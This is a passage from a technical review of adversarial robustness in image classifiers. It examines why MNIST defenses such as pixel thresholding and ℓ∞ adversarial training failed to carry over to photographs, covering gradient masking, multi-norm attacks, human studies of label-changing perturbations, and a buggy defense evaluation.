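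Enlarging a digit adds no detail, whereas a larger photograph usually contains more. Malekzadeh Goradel, Pancino and colleagues (2026), in *The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control*, call the enlarged-MNIST result inconclusive because the images are too simple. They shrank large photographs to four sizes, from 64 by 64 to 400 by 400 pixels, and trained 192 networks on three datasets, with several designs and defenses. They measured the mean squared change needed to fool a network on 90% of the images.

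Networks were generally easier to fool on larger photographs, even after adversarial training. For one adversarially trained network on pictures of food, the typical change per pixel value needed to fool it fell from about 0.018 at the smallest image size to 0.0075 at the largest. Size therefore matters for photographs, but probably not enough to explain the gap between MNIST and CIFAR-10. Going from 64 by 64 to 128 by 128 pixels quadruples the number of pixel values, about the same increase as from MNIST to CIFAR-10, but it reduced the typical change by only a third. The usual CIFAR-10 budget is about a tenth of the MNIST budget, yet robust accuracy is still much lower on CIFAR-10. Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues leave open whether the effect of size comes from the images or from the way networks process them.

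### Amount of training data

MNIST has 60,000 training images and CIFAR-10 has 50,000, so the number of images alone can hardly explain the gap in robustness. Fashion-MNIST has the same number as MNIST and is still much harder to defend. But photographs may need more training images than digits do, judging by the Gaussian and Bernoulli models.

Ding and colleagues found signs that CIFAR-10 has too few training images for robust training. When they trained on subsets of different sizes, robust accuracy on MNIST test images stopped improving at about 27,000 training images, while on CIFAR-10 it was still rising with the full set. Making their CIFAR-10 network four times as wide raised robust accuracy on the training images from 50.4% to 90.3% but lowered it on test images from 45.5% to 43.2%.

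The shortage of training data depends partly on pixel values. With p = 16, the wide network had 99.9% robust accuracy on training images and 79.4% on test images, so saturation reduced the gap from 47 points to about 20 with the same number of photographs. More data would probably help on the original photographs, but making their pixels nearly binary had a large effect without extra data.

### Digits and objects in the same image

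Recognizing digits may be an easier task to do robustly than recognizing animals. Kunhardt, Deza and Poggio (2021), in *The Effects of Image Distribution and Task on Adversarial Robustness*, tested this by averaging each MNIST digit with a CIFAR-10 photograph. For each of three network designs, they trained 20 networks to name the digit in the blended image and 20 to name the object. They then compared how quickly accuracy fell as the perturbation budget grew from 0 to 0.3. They divided each network's accuracy by its clean accuracy so that the easier task would not benefit from its higher starting accuracy.

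After the first pass through the training data, networks given the same kind of blended image were more robust if they classified the digit than if they classified the object. But classifying a digit was less robust in a blended image than in a plain one, so both the task and the image affect robustness.

The loss of robustness on blended digits fits the threshold explanation. In a blended image, the digit's background pixels lie between 0 and 0.5, and its full-ink pixels lie between 0.5 and 1. A threshold at 0.5 can still recover the digit from a clean image, but there is no longer an empty range between background and ink, so even a small change can push many pixels across the threshold.

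This evidence is weaker than the evidence from the retrained datasets. Kunhardt and colleagues attacked only with FGSM and did not use adversarial training, so they measured undefended networks under a weak attack. The effect of the task might be larger or smaller in networks trained to resist PGD.

### What remains unexplained

Some results do not fit a simple rule about binary pixels. Ding and colleagues made CIFAR-10 photographs brighter or darker by raising each pixel value to a power between 0.6 and 1.4, as cameras and image editors do to adjust exposure. Ordinary networks were about equally accurate on all versions, but the clean and robust accuracy of adversarially trained networks varied widely. The photographs were far from binary in every version, and the paper does not explain why exposure affects adversarially trained networks so much.

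Binarized digits and fully saturated photographs also needed different amounts of training data, even though every pixel in both is 0 or 1, so the arrangement of the pixels must matter as well as their values. A digit is a few strokes on an empty background, while a saturated photograph is a complicated pattern of black, white and strong colors.

Ding and colleagues tested saturated photographs only at 8/255, about a tenth of the budget for digits. If the original pixel values were evenly spread, then after saturation with p = 16, a change of 0.3 could push only 1.7% of them across 0.5, a smaller share than in MNIST. Thresholding should therefore protect these photographs well against changes of 0.3, and a test at that budget would show whether adversarial training can find such a solution on images more complex than digits.

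The causes will be difficult to separate further because they tend to change together. Xiong and colleagues note in their survey that most studies examine one property of the data at a time, although changing one often changes others. For example, reducing the number of pixels can also bring the classes closer together. Saturation makes pixels more binary, but it also increases contrast and moves classes apart. The test on digits with reduced contrast is the best attempt so far to hold one of these properties constant, and none of these studies reports the same test on photographs.

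## Did the network resist other kinds of change?

The challenge network resisted small changes spread over every pixel, but not large changes to a few pixels. Schott and colleagues could fool it by changing a median of four pixels, while a network with ordinary training needed nine changed pixels. Against perturbations measured by ℓ2 distance, it did only slightly better than the ordinarily trained network. Mądry and colleagues had reported much stronger ℓ2 resistance, but their attack relied on gradients that the network's learned thresholds had hidden.

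### How small a change was enough

The table shows the median size of the smallest adversarial change that Schott and colleagues found for each test image, and the accuracy when changes were limited to a fixed size.

| Norm | Median, undefended network | Median, challenge network | Budget | Accuracy, undefended network | Accuracy, challenge network |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ℓ∞ | 0.08 | 0.34 | 0.3 | 0% | 88% |
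| ℓ2 | 1.1 | 1.4 | 1.5 | 8% | 35% |
| ℓ0 | 9 pixels | 4 pixels | 12 pixels | 19% | 0% |

Adversarial training made the network about four times as hard to fool in ℓ∞ and slightly harder in ℓ2, but less than half as hard in ℓ0. Schott and colleagues say the ℓ2 changes needed to fool it are as small as for undefended networks. This is a little harsh, because its 35% accuracy at an ℓ2 budget of 1.5 is well above the undefended network's 8%, but it is far below what the ℓ∞ results might lead a reader to expect.

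The ℓ0 figures come from the Pointwise Attack, which uses only the network's predicted labels. It turns random pixels black or white until the network misclassifies the image, then restores the pixels one by one, keeping each restoration that leaves the label wrong. The random dots alone fooled the challenge network after a median of 13.5 changed pixels, compared with 44 for the undefended network.

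### Why a few large changes get through

The pair of soft thresholds ReLU(x − 0.3) − ReLU(x − 0.7) gives 0 for background and 0.4 for full ink. An attacker with an ℓ2 budget of 1.4 could raise all 784 pixels of an empty area by 0.05, since 0.05 × √784 = 1.4. Every pixel would stay below 0.3, so the output would still be 0 everywhere.

The attacker could instead raise just four background pixels to 0.7, since 0.7 × √4 is also 1.4. The output at each pixel is then 0.4, the same as for full ink. The thresholds, which completely removed the first change, turn this one into four solid black dots.

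Rounding has the same weakness, because a background pixel only has to reach 0.5 to count as full ink. The median ℓ2 change needed to fool the thresholded network of Schott and colleagues was 0.9, lower than the 1.1 for the undefended network.

The thresholds only partly explain why the challenge network was worse than an undefended one against ℓ0 attacks. The training attacks probably contributed too. They could never raise a background pixel above 0.3, so during training a pixel at 0.7 or more was always real ink, and the network could treat it as strong evidence. The first layer also copies single pixels, while an ordinary filter combines a patch of 25, so one stray dot affects its output less.

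### How gradient masking hid the weakness

Mądry and colleagues tested their network with a version of PGD that limits the ℓ2 length of the change. They wrote that the network "retains significant resistance" to such changes, with quite good accuracy even when the length could reach 4.5. Schott and colleagues read the paper's plot as showing that the median length needed to fool the network was more than 5, but they measured 1.4 in their own tests.

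Their 1.4 came from the Boundary Attack, which uses only the network's decisions. It starts from an image that the network gets wrong and moves toward the original in small random steps, keeping only the steps that leave the answer wrong. The table compares this attack with other ℓ2 attacks.

| Attack | Uses the network's gradients | Median, undefended network | Median, challenge network |
|---|---|---|---|
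| Iterative gradient attack (PGD) | Yes | 1.1 | 4.8 |
| DeepFool | Yes | 1.2 | 9.0 |
| Transferred from another network | No | 1.1 | 3.7 |
| Random Gaussian noise | No | 5.2 | 5.4 |
| Boundary Attack | No | 1.2 | 1.4 |

On the undefended network, the gradient attacks and the Boundary Attack needed changes of about the same size. On the challenge network, PGD needed changes more than three times as large as the Boundary Attack did, and was hardly better than random noise. DeepFool, another gradient attack, was worse than noise. Attacks with more information did worse, which is the usual warning sign of gradient masking.

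Tramèr and Boneh traced the failure to the three learned thresholds. In the secret network, these are approximately:

- ReLU(0.6 · (x − 0.3))
- ReLU(1.34 · (x − 0.3))
- ReLU(0.86 · (x − 0.7))

Background pixels have zero gradient at all three, so PGD uses its ℓ2 budget on other pixels. When Tramèr and Boneh plotted the loss, it was flat almost everywhere, with sudden jumps where a pixel crosses a threshold. The Boundary Attack can find these jumps because it does not need gradients.

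They also measured the effect on a network of the same design trained against ℓ∞ attacks. With an ℓ2 budget of 2, its accuracy was 78.1% under PGD but 14.0% under the Boundary Attack. In ℓ∞, PGD was the stronger attack, with accuracy of 91.1% compared with 98.5% under an attack that uses only the network's decisions. Changes of up to 0.3 per pixel rarely cross a threshold, so the same network can mask gradients in ℓ2 but not in ℓ∞. PGD's overestimate of ℓ2 robustness therefore does not undermine the ℓ∞ result.

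The original ℓ2 results showed high accuracy against changes of up to 4.5. Mądry and colleagues noted that changes of this size could confuse even a person, and the closest 4 and 9 in Goodfellow's measurements are only 2.83 apart. The high accuracy was therefore a reason to suspect that the attack was too weak.

### ℓ1 attacks from other networks

An attacker can avoid masked gradients by computing the change on a different network. Sharma and Chen did this with the elastic-net attack (EAD), which searches for an image x close to the original x₀ by minimizing

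c · f(x, t) + β‖x − x₀‖₁ + ‖x − x₀‖₂²

The first term falls as the network's score for a wrong label t rises relative to its other scores, and stops falling once t leads by a chosen margin. The other two terms keep the change small in ℓ1 and ℓ2. Setting β to 0 removes the ℓ1 term, which favors changes concentrated on a few pixels.

They attacked three ordinary networks at once and submitted the resulting images to the challenge network. With an ℓ1 term in the attack, 94.5% of the images fooled it at one margin, with a mean ℓ1 change of 34.3. Without that term, 71.3% fooled it at the same margin, with a mean ℓ1 change of 51.0. The more effective attack used less total change but concentrated it more, as expected from the threshold explanation.

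PGD examples transferred from the same networks reached 99.9%, but only with a budget of 0.8 per pixel and a mean ℓ1 change of 270.5. That comparison is less informative because no classifier can withstand a budget above 0.5.

Sharma and Chen argue that their images look almost unaltered, but the examples they show for this attack come from a smaller margin, at which the mean ℓ1 change was 19.2 and the attack succeeded on only 39.9% of images. The changes that succeeded more often had a mean ℓ2 length of 4.2, three times the median that the Boundary Attack needed. Their experiment showed that attacks outside the ℓ∞ budget could succeed even without access to the network's weights, but the changes it used were much larger than necessary.

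### Rotations and stray dots

Tramèr and colleagues tried changes that hardly affect whether a person can read a digit. They rotated each image by 20 degrees, which alone caused less than 5% error, and then ran an iterative ℓ∞ attack with the usual budget of 0.3. Accuracy fell to 65%, and to below 50% when they also flipped five random pixels in each image before the attack. An ordinary network with thresholded inputs gave similar results in both tests, which is further evidence that the two networks resist attacks similarly.

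The combination did more damage than its parts. This may be partly because rotating an image usually blends neighboring pixels, which turns sharp edges gray and leaves more pixels close enough to the thresholds for the ℓ∞ attack to push them across. A tilted digit is also less familiar to the network, so the attack may not need to change it as much to cause an error.

An attacker who can choose the rotation does far better. Tramèr and Boneh allowed rotations of up to 30 degrees and shifts of up to three pixels in each direction, and tried them all. Their ℓ∞-trained network classified only 0.2% of images correctly when the attacker could either move the image in this way or make an ℓ∞ change.

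Training on both kinds of attack raised this accuracy to 83.8%, so the network could learn to handle the movements. But accuracy fell to 62.6% when the attacker could combine a smaller movement with a smaller ℓ∞ change. Defending against each kind of change does not necessarily protect against combinations of them.

### Images that contain no digit

Schott and colleagues also tested images made from random noise instead of digits. They followed the gradient to raise the network's probability for a chosen digit to at least 90%. The images made for the digit 1 do not look like a 1 or anything else, yet both the undefended network and the challenge network classified them as 1s with high confidence. Their own classifier, which compares an image with a learned model of each digit, gave less confident answers.

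These images do not contradict any robust accuracy figure, because they are far from any test image. Adversarial training teaches a network to keep its answer the same near real digits, but does not teach it to be unsure about noise. The images are, however, evidence against a more generous interpretation of the 2017 result, that the network became robust by learning what digits look like.

### Did Mądry and colleagues claim more than ℓ∞ robustness?

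One reply to these criticisms is that Mądry and colleagues claimed robustness only in ℓ∞. They focused on ℓ∞ attacks and called broader measures of similarity an important direction for future research. Tramèr and Boneh consider it "somewhat unfair" to describe the network as overfitted to ℓ∞, because it does exactly what it was trained to do.

The reply is right about the headline figure, but the paper also reported strong ℓ2 resistance and concluded that the MNIST networks were "very robust" against a wide range of adversaries and large perturbations. The ℓ2 claim was wrong, and the paper had given readers reason to take it as a sign of general robustness.

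If the challenge network had recognized digits by their shape, it would probably have become more resistant to stray dots as well. It became less resistant, which suggests that its ℓ∞ accuracy came largely from a property of MNIST pixels that photographs do not share.

### Why robustness in one norm can cost robustness in another

Tramèr and Boneh prove that in some problems no classifier can resist both ℓ∞ and ℓ1 attacks. In their example, the label y is +1 or −1 with equal probability. One strong feature, x₀, equals y with probability at least one half and −y otherwise. Each of d weak features is normally distributed with mean yη and standard deviation 1, where η = α/√d and α is a constant.

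With d = 784 and α = 2, for instance, η is about 0.07. A single weak feature is nearly useless, but for the class +1 the sum of all 784 has a mean of 56 and a standard deviation of 28, so its sign gives the right label about 98% of the time. An ℓ1 attack with a budget of 2 can lower this sum by at most 2, but an ℓ∞ attack that shifts every feature by 2η, or about 0.14, lowers it by 112 and reverses the answer. A shift of 0.14 cannot change the sign of the strong feature, but an ℓ1 attacker can use the whole budget of 2 on that feature and turn +1 into −1.

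Suppose the strong feature indicates +1 and the weak ones indicate −1. The input could be a +1 after an ℓ∞ attack or a −1 after an ℓ1 attack, and the classifier cannot distinguish the two. Either prediction is wrong in one of these cases, so its average accuracy under the two attacks is at most 50%, no better than guessing.

Real digits are not built this way, and people can read them despite both kinds of change, so the theorem does not set a limit for MNIST. But it shows why a network might have to rely on different features for different norms.

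### Training against several norms at once

Tramèr and Boneh tried to make MNIST networks resist several kinds of attack by training them against ℓ∞, ℓ2 and ℓ1 attacks together, with budgets of 0.3, 2 and 10. They measured union accuracy, the share of images that the network classified correctly under every attack in all three norms. Training on all three adversarial examples for each image gave a union accuracy of 49.9%, and training on only the one with the highest loss gave 52.4%. Training against ℓ∞ alone gave 6.8%.

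Gradient masking again contributed to the problem. Both networks learned thresholds to resist the ℓ∞ attacks, which also masked the gradients that the ℓ2 and ℓ1 attacks used in training relied on. The training loss therefore fell without an equal gain in robustness. The second version's ℓ2 accuracy was 75.7% under PGD but 59.7% under the Boundary Attack. Training against PGD does not guarantee that a network will avoid gradient masking, even though PGD is a strong attack in other settings.

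Maini, Wong and Kolter (2019), in *Adversarial Robustness Against the Union of Multiple Perturbation Models*, combined ℓ∞, ℓ2 and ℓ1 attacks into one. At each iteration, their method, multi steepest descent (MSD), finds the best step in each norm and takes the one that raises the loss most. They used MSD to train networks with the same design as the challenge network, and larger networks for CIFAR-10. The CIFAR-10 perturbation budgets were 0.03 in ℓ∞, 0.5 in ℓ2 and 12 in ℓ1.

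| Dataset and training attack | Clean accuracy | ℓ∞ | ℓ2 | ℓ1 | All three |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, ℓ∞ only | 99.1% | 90.3% | 13.6% | 4.2% | 3.7% |
| MNIST, ℓ2 only | 99.2% | 0.4% | 69.2% | 43.4% | 0.4% |
| MNIST, MSD | 98.3% | 62.7% | 67.9% | 65.0% | 58.4% |
| CIFAR-10, ℓ∞ only | 83.3% | 50.7% | 57.3% | 16.0% | 15.6% |
| CIFAR-10, ℓ2 only | 90.2% | 28.3% | 61.6% | 46.6% | 27.5% |
| CIFAR-10, MSD | 81.1% | 48.0% | 64.3% | 53.0% | 47.0% |

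Maini and colleagues raised union accuracy on MNIST to 58.4% with MSD. A network they trained on the worst of three separate attacks, as Tramèr and Boneh had done, reached only 42.1%. They also found that gradient-free attacks more easily fooled networks with more threshold filters in the first layer, and that MSD produced fewer of these filters.

Protecting against all three norms lowered ℓ∞ accuracy by 28 points on MNIST but by less than three on CIFAR-10. Robustness also carried over from ℓ∞ to ℓ2 much better on CIFAR-10, where the network trained for ℓ∞ did almost as well in ℓ2 as the one trained for ℓ2. This is what one would expect if the MNIST network relied on thresholds, which help in only one norm, and the CIFAR-10 network had no such shortcut.

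MNIST was 40 points ahead of CIFAR-10 under ℓ∞ attacks alone, but only 11 points ahead under attacks in all three norms. The size of the lead depends on the attack budgets, which differ between the datasets and are partly set by convention. Still, MNIST looks much less easy to defend once the attacker can also make large changes to a few pixels.

### Recent results

The 58.4% from 2019 is apparently still the best measured union accuracy on MNIST at these budgets, because later work on several norms has mostly used photographs. Jiang and Singh (*RAMP*, 2024) raised union accuracy on CIFAR-10 to 53.3%, with nearly the same budgets as Maini and colleagues. They fine-tuned networks that were already robust in one norm and added a penalty that keeps the network's outputs similar under the two strongest kinds of attack. Their best result on ImageNet was 29.1%. *S2O* (2026) adds another training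 penalty to their method and reports the best union accuracy so far on CIFAR-10.

Harder datasets leave more room for improvement. *Robust CurveMoE* (2026) combines several networks and chooses between them for each image. It reports 18.23% on CIFAR-100, a version of CIFAR with 100 classes, and 39.65% on a 100-class part of ImageNet. In the same tests, MSD, a method from 2019, reached 15.21% and 35.84%, only three to four points lower.

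Networks trained for provable robustness specialize in a similar way. *Towards Generalized Certified Robustness with Multi-Norm Training* (Jiang, Cheung and Singh, 2024) reports that a CIFAR-10 network trained for certified ℓ∞ robustness had a certified accuracy of 6.0% against ℓ2 perturbations, while one trained for ℓ2 robustness had 0% against ℓ∞ perturbations.

Tests in a single norm still overstate the robustness of current networks. *Auto-ART* (2026) tested ten models from RobustBench, a public leaderboard of robust classifiers, and found that accuracy in the worst norm was on average 23.5 points lower than in ℓ∞. In the ℓ∞-trained models it examined more closely, ℓ1 attacks lowered accuracy the most, as they had on the MNIST network that Maini and colleagues trained against ℓ∞ alone.

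## Do the permitted changes leave the digit the same?

Some permitted changes turn one digit into another. When a researcher edited digits by hand within the usual budget of 0.3, people read 26% of them as a different digit. At 0.4, the figure was 88%. Robust accuracy still counts the original label as correct for these images, so at large budgets a network can get a high score by missing real changes.

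### The opposite kind of mistake

An ordinary adversarial example changes the network's answer but not the digit. *Exploiting Excessive Invariance caused by Norm-Bounded Adversarial Robustness*, by Jacobsen and colleagues, studies the reverse case, in which the digit changes but the network's answer does not. The paper calls such an image an invariance-based adversarial example. If f(x) is the model's answer for a test image x and O(x) is the label people would give it, an altered image x′ qualifies when

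f(x′) = f(x) and O(x′) ≠ O(x)

This definition sets no limit on the size of the change. In *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*, Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020) add the condition ‖x′ − x‖ ≤ ε and require that people still recognize some digit in x′. Without a limit, an attacker who starts from an 8 could submit any unaltered digit that the model mistakes for an 8.

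Jacobsen and colleagues illustrate the problem with a toy model that thresholds its input at 0.5. Suppose a clean image shows a 1, with pixel values of 1 for ink and 0 for background, and an attacker may change each pixel by up to 0.49. The attacker draws the extra strokes of a 4 at 0.49 and fades the original stroke to 0.51. Old and new strokes now differ by only 0.02, so a person sees an evenly gray 4. The threshold erases the new strokes and restores the old one to full ink, so any classifier placed after it receives the same input for both images and cannot tell them apart.

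With a budget of 0.3, new strokes can reach only 0.3 and the original stroke can fade only to 0.7. The new strokes are still much fainter than the original, and only a test with people can show which digit they see.

### What people saw

Tramèr and colleagues used a program to alter 100 random MNIST test images. For each image, it rotated, shifted, sheared and resized training images of other digits to find a close match. It then changed each pixel value in the test image by at most ε to bring it closer to the match. For ℓ0 changes, it instead copied from the match only the groups of pixels that seemed necessary to change the digit, a median of 25 pixels in the successful cases. One of the researchers also altered 50 test images by hand, using an image editor that enforced the limit on changes.

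Forty people each labeled 100 digits, half of them unaltered. They all gave the same label to 98 out of 100 unaltered images.

| Change | Images in which people saw a new digit |
|---|---|
| None | 0% |
| ℓ0, automatic | 55% |
| ℓ∞, ε = 0.3, automatic | 21% |
| ℓ∞, ε = 0.3, by hand | 26% |
| ℓ∞, ε = 0.4, automatic | 37% |
| ℓ∞, ε = 0.4, by hand | 88% |

The automatic figures may be slightly too high. The 2020 paper describes a success as an image that at least 70% of the judges gave the same new label, but its counts for the ℓ0 images add up to 107 out of 100. The 2019 paper, which first reported the study, gives 48 successes at the 70% threshold instead of 55, and 14 instead of 21 for ℓ∞ changes of 0.3. The higher figures probably count the most common answer, even when fewer than 70% of the judges chose it.

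Both sets of figures are also lower bounds on how often an attacker could succeed, because a better method might change more digits. At ε = 0.4, the researcher working by hand succeeded more than twice as often as the program.

### How often the models agreed with people

Tramèr and colleagues then tested several models on the automatically altered images in which people had seen a new digit. The table compares how often each model agreed with people on these images with its usual robust accuracy. ABS, a classifier by Schott and colleagues, compares an image with a learned model of each digit. Binary ABS is the same classifier with thresholded input.

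| Model | Robust accuracy, ε = 0.3 | Agreement with people, ε = 0.3 | Robust accuracy, ε = 0.4 | Agreement with people, ε = 0.4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Undefended | 0% | 33% | 0% | 51% |
| Trained against ℓ∞ attacks of 0.3 | 92% | 0% | 7% | 16% |
| Binary ABS | 77% | 0% | 60% | 8% |
| ABS | 8% | 14% | 0% | 18% |
| Trained against ℓ2 attacks | 1% | 5% | 0% | 19% |

The two models with high robust accuracy at 0.3 never gave the new digit. But ABS and the ℓ2-trained network did badly on both kinds of robustness, so the table does not show a simple trade-off between the two. The samples are also small. Only 21 images changed digit at 0.3, so the undefended network's 33% is seven images.

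The result also depends on which undefended network is used. In the 2019 paper, a different undefended network agreed with people on none of the ℓ∞ images, as did the robust models. The 2020 paper used a ResNet-18, whose design is larger than the challenge network's, and the difference in size could explain part of its advantage.

It is fairer to compare networks that share the challenge network's design and differ only in the perturbation budget used in training. Tramèr and colleagues found that the larger this budget was, the less often a network's labels matched people's. Training at 0.4 worked here, probably because it began with weaker attacks, although it had failed for Sharma and Chen. It raised robust accuracy at 0.4 from 7% to 90%, a large improvement by the usual measure, but a person can turn most digits into other digits within that budget.

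Rauter, Nocker and colleagues found the same pattern with the challenge network's design in *On the Effect of Adversarial Training Against Invariance-based Adversarial Examples* (2023). Adversarial training at 0.3 raised robust accuracy from 0% to 88.9%, while agreement with people on hand-altered digits fell from 80.0% to 57.9%. When they added 500 label-changing images to the training, with labels chosen by ten people, robust accuracy was 79.0% and agreement was 71.0%. Earlier in that training run the figures were 87% and 76%, so the conflict may be less severe than the final figures suggest. The labels had to come from people because the program that made the images did not label them correctly. When they retrained an ordinary network on the program's labels, its clean accuracy dropped to 7.9%.

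### A correct proof about the wrong label

A model with proven robustness can still have this problem. Tramèr and colleagues tested a model with a certified accuracy of 87% at ε = 0.4. On the 100 automatically altered images, the model gave the original test label 96% of the time but agreed with people only 63% of the time. On the 50 images altered by hand, it agreed with people 12% of the time, close to the 10% expected from random guessing.

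The proof is mathematically correct, but it guarantees that the model will keep the original label even when people see a different digit. If the hand-altered images are typical, an attacker can change the digit in 88% of test images. At least 75% of test images are then both certified and open to such a change, so the model is guaranteed to misclassify their altered versions.

The same reasoning applies to the challenge network, which has a robust accuracy of 88% at 0.3. If an attacker can change 26% of digits at that budget, at least 14 of those 88 points probably come from images whose label the network would wrongly keep after the change. With the stricter count of 14% for the automatic method, that figure could be as low as two points. This problem therefore inflated the 2017 result only mildly, but it makes results at 0.4 hard to interpret.

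### Why no single budget is right

For each image x, let ε\*(x) be the size of the smallest change that makes people see a different digit. If a model keeps its answer for all changes up to some size larger than ε\*(x), it must be wrong about some altered image. A model that is robust only up to ε\*(x) may still fail on larger changes that leave the digit readable.

A distance measure would avoid both mistakes if it always placed images of the same digit closer together than images of different digits. Pixel norms lack this property, as Goodfellow's comparison of an added stroke with random noise showed. Tramèr and colleagues prove that finding such a measure is as hard as solving the classification task, because anyone who had one could store a single example of each digit and label every new image by the nearest example.

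Simple substitutes have not worked well either. *Should Adversarial Attacks Use Pixel p-Norm?* (2019) compared several measures with people's judgments of when the difference between two images is just noticeable, and none of them matched, including one based on a neural network's internal features.

Training does not reveal the mistake, because MNIST contains few images that lie between two digits. Tramèr and colleagues illustrate this with an artificial task. The true label is the sign of a feature x₁, which is always +½ or −½. A second feature, x₂, is +1 or −1 and is only weakly related to the label in general, but in the cleaned-up dataset it matches the label with probability at least 1 − α/2, where α is small. A classifier that uses only x₂ keeps that accuracy against every ℓ∞ change of up to 0.99. But a change slightly larger than ½ can reverse the sign of x₁, and with it the true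 label, so an attacker can make this classifier wrong every time.

A possible example on MNIST is the number of pixels above 0.5, which helps identify an 8 in the dataset and survives most changes of 0.4. It is a poor definition of an 8 because a thick pen would also raise the count. Training on rotated and shifted digits made networks agree with people more often, but those trained at large budgets still did worse than an undefended network.

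### Digits that make two models disagree

Golan, Raju and Kriegeskorte (2019), in *Controversial stimuli*, avoid the question of which budget preserves the label. They start from random noise and adjust the pixels until one model sees, for example, a 7 and no 3, while another sees a 3 and no 7. The score they maximize is

min{ p_A(7), 1 − p_A(3), p_B(3), 1 − p_B(7) }

where p_A and p_B are the probabilities that the two models assign to each digit. The score is high only if all four terms are. At least one model must then be wrong, and people decide which.

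Golan and colleagues compared nine MNIST models in this way. Thirty people looked at 720 of these images and 100 ordinary test digits, and rated how likely each of the ten digits was to be present. ABS predicted their ratings best. The ℓ2-trained network by Mądry and colleagues came fourth, and their ℓ∞-trained network was in the next group, which did significantly worse. No model predicted a person's ratings as well as other people's ratings did.

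The ranking was different for photographs. In a second experiment with seven CIFAR-10 models and 60 people, the ℓ∞-trained and ℓ2-trained networks both did better than the networks with ordinary training, and only one model beat them. This fits the explanation that ℓ∞ training on MNIST mostly teaches a network to threshold, while on photographs the network has to learn features that people also use. The evidence is indirect, because the images start from noise and most are far from any real digit or photograph.

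### What a larger budget rewards

A leaderboard that kept raising the budget would eventually penalize correct answers. At ε = 0.4, a person would give the original label to at most 12% of the hand-altered digits, and so would score far below the model with 87% certified accuracy. A network could score well by ignoring any stroke fainter than 0.4.

Small changes to the budget also affect the ranking. Schott and colleagues note that the challenge network beats Binary ABS at 0.3, but Binary ABS would win easily at 0.35. At 0.4, Binary ABS has 60% robust accuracy, compared with 7% for an ℓ∞-trained network. But Binary ABS recognized the new digit in only 8% of the images that people had relabeled, so its lead at 0.4 is weak evidence that it recognizes digits better.

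### Do smaller budgets avoid the problem?

One reply is that the budget can be set too small to change any digit. Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2020) argue in *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness* that the usual budgets are already small enough. They measured the ℓ∞ distance from each training image to the nearest training image of another class. The smallest distance was 0.737 on MNIST, where they took 0.1 as the typical budget, and 0.212 on CIFAR-10, where the budget is 0.031.

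They also prove that if images of different classes are always at least 2r apart, some classifier is perfectly accurate under every change smaller than r. This classifier picks the class nearest to the image. An image moved by less than r is still closer to its own class than to any other, so the answer stays the same.

This shows that accuracy and robustness need not conflict on the images in a dataset, but it doesn't show that the labels remain valid after the permitted changes. Half of 0.737 is about 0.37, so a budget of 0.3 would be safe on MNIST by this test, but the human study shows that it is not. The measurement covers only images in the dataset, and an attacker can create an image outside it, such as a 1 with a faint 4 drawn over it.

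A budget of 0.1 is much easier to justify because it allows only very faint new strokes. Robust accuracy at that budget is probably a fair measure of robustness to changes that leave the digit the same. But Tramèr and colleagues found that even networks trained at budgets below 0.1 were more likely than undefended ones to keep their original prediction when a larger change altered the digit. The same was true of a network trained at 0.2 and tested on changes of 0.3, even though its robust accuracy at 0.3 was only 6%. For photographs, *A New Kind of Adversarial Example* (2026) still describes it as an open question how robustness at small budgets affects a model's tendency to ignore large changes.

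### Attacked photographs

The CIFAR-10 budget of 8/255 seems less likely to change what an image shows. *Scaling Adversarial Training to Large Perturbation Bounds* (Addepalli, Jain and colleagues, 2022) describes changes of this size as imperceptible. At 16/255 some attacked photographs look partly like another class, and at 32/255 many show a different one. In the paper's example at 16/255, a frog has begun to look like a deer, but standard adversarial training would still label it a frog. Training at that budget lowered one network's clean accuracy from 81.12% to 64.93%. Addepalli and colleagues reduce the conflict between label and appearance by letting the network's answer shift partway toward the new class on such images.

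A change of up to 8/255 per pixel may sometimes change a photograph's correct label. In *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024) trained a CIFAR-10 network with 73.71% robust accuracy. Three people then labeled the 2,629 attacked photographs that the network got wrong, and were right about 64% of the time on average. If people labeled all the other attacked photographs correctly, their accuracy on the whole test set would be 90.46%. The paper's forecast of robust accuracy for networks with unlimited data and computation also levels off near 90%.

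Bartoldson and colleagues used GPT-4 as a fourth judge and classed 727 of the photographs as invalid, meaning that they no longer clearly showed the original object. In 39% of these, most of the people made the same mistake as the network. Leaving out the invalid photographs raised the network's robust accuracy to 79.49% and the estimate for people to 96.46%.

These figures are rough, because all three people belonged to the research team and some of the photographs were hard to recognize even before the attack. They also cannot be compared directly with the MNIST results, because the CIFAR-10 attack was designed to fool a network, and any change in what people saw was a side effect. Someone trying to change the object on purpose might succeed more often. Invalid photographs explain only a small part of the gap between MNIST and CIFAR-10, since the network still misclassified about a fifth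 of the valid ones after an attack.

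## Which defenses worked on MNIST and failed on natural images?

Rounding pixels and fitting a separate model to each digit both worked on MNIST but failed on natural images because the two kinds of data differ. Many other defenses appeared to work only because they were tested with weak attacks, and stronger attacks broke them on digits too. Adversarial training did carry over to photographs, but with much lower accuracy. The best network on a public leaderboard now withstands attacks on 75% of CIFAR-10 photographs, while the 2017 challenge network withstood attacks nearly ten times as large on 88% of digits.

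### Sabre with and without rounding

Sabre is the clearest example of a defense that MNIST made look good, because one researcher attacked it on both MNIST and CIFAR-10, with and without rounding. Sabre processes each image to remove an attacker's changes, then passes the result to an adversarially trained network. The Sabre paper, accepted at a leading security conference in 2024, reported that attacks at 8/255 succeeded on only 11% of CIFAR-10 images, compared with 29% for the best earlier defense.

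Carlini (2024), in *Cutting through buggy adversarial example defenses*, found that a bug in Sabre's evaluation code had given the attack poor gradients. After he corrected one line, Sabre's accuracy under attack fell to 0% on both MNIST and CIFAR-10. Sabre's authors responded by adding a rounding step that their paper had not described. It rounded pixel values to 0 or 1 for digits and to one decimal place (11 levels) for photographs.

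| Version of Sabre | Dataset | Levels per pixel | Attacks that succeeded |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | MNIST | No rounding | 100% |
| Original | CIFAR-10 | No rounding | 100% |
| With rounding | MNIST | 2 | 21% |
| With finer rounding | MNIST | 11 | 100% |
| With rounding | CIFAR-10 | 11 | 100% |

The two MNIST rows with rounding differ only in the number of levels. With 11 levels, an attacker who can change a pixel by 0.3 can move it three levels up or down, and the protection disappears. All of Sabre's robustness on digits therefore came from two-level rounding. The rest of the defense may have made it less robust, since Carlini cites an attack success rate of only 13% against rounding alone. That comparison is rough, because Schott and colleagues fooled their own thresholded network on 36% of images.

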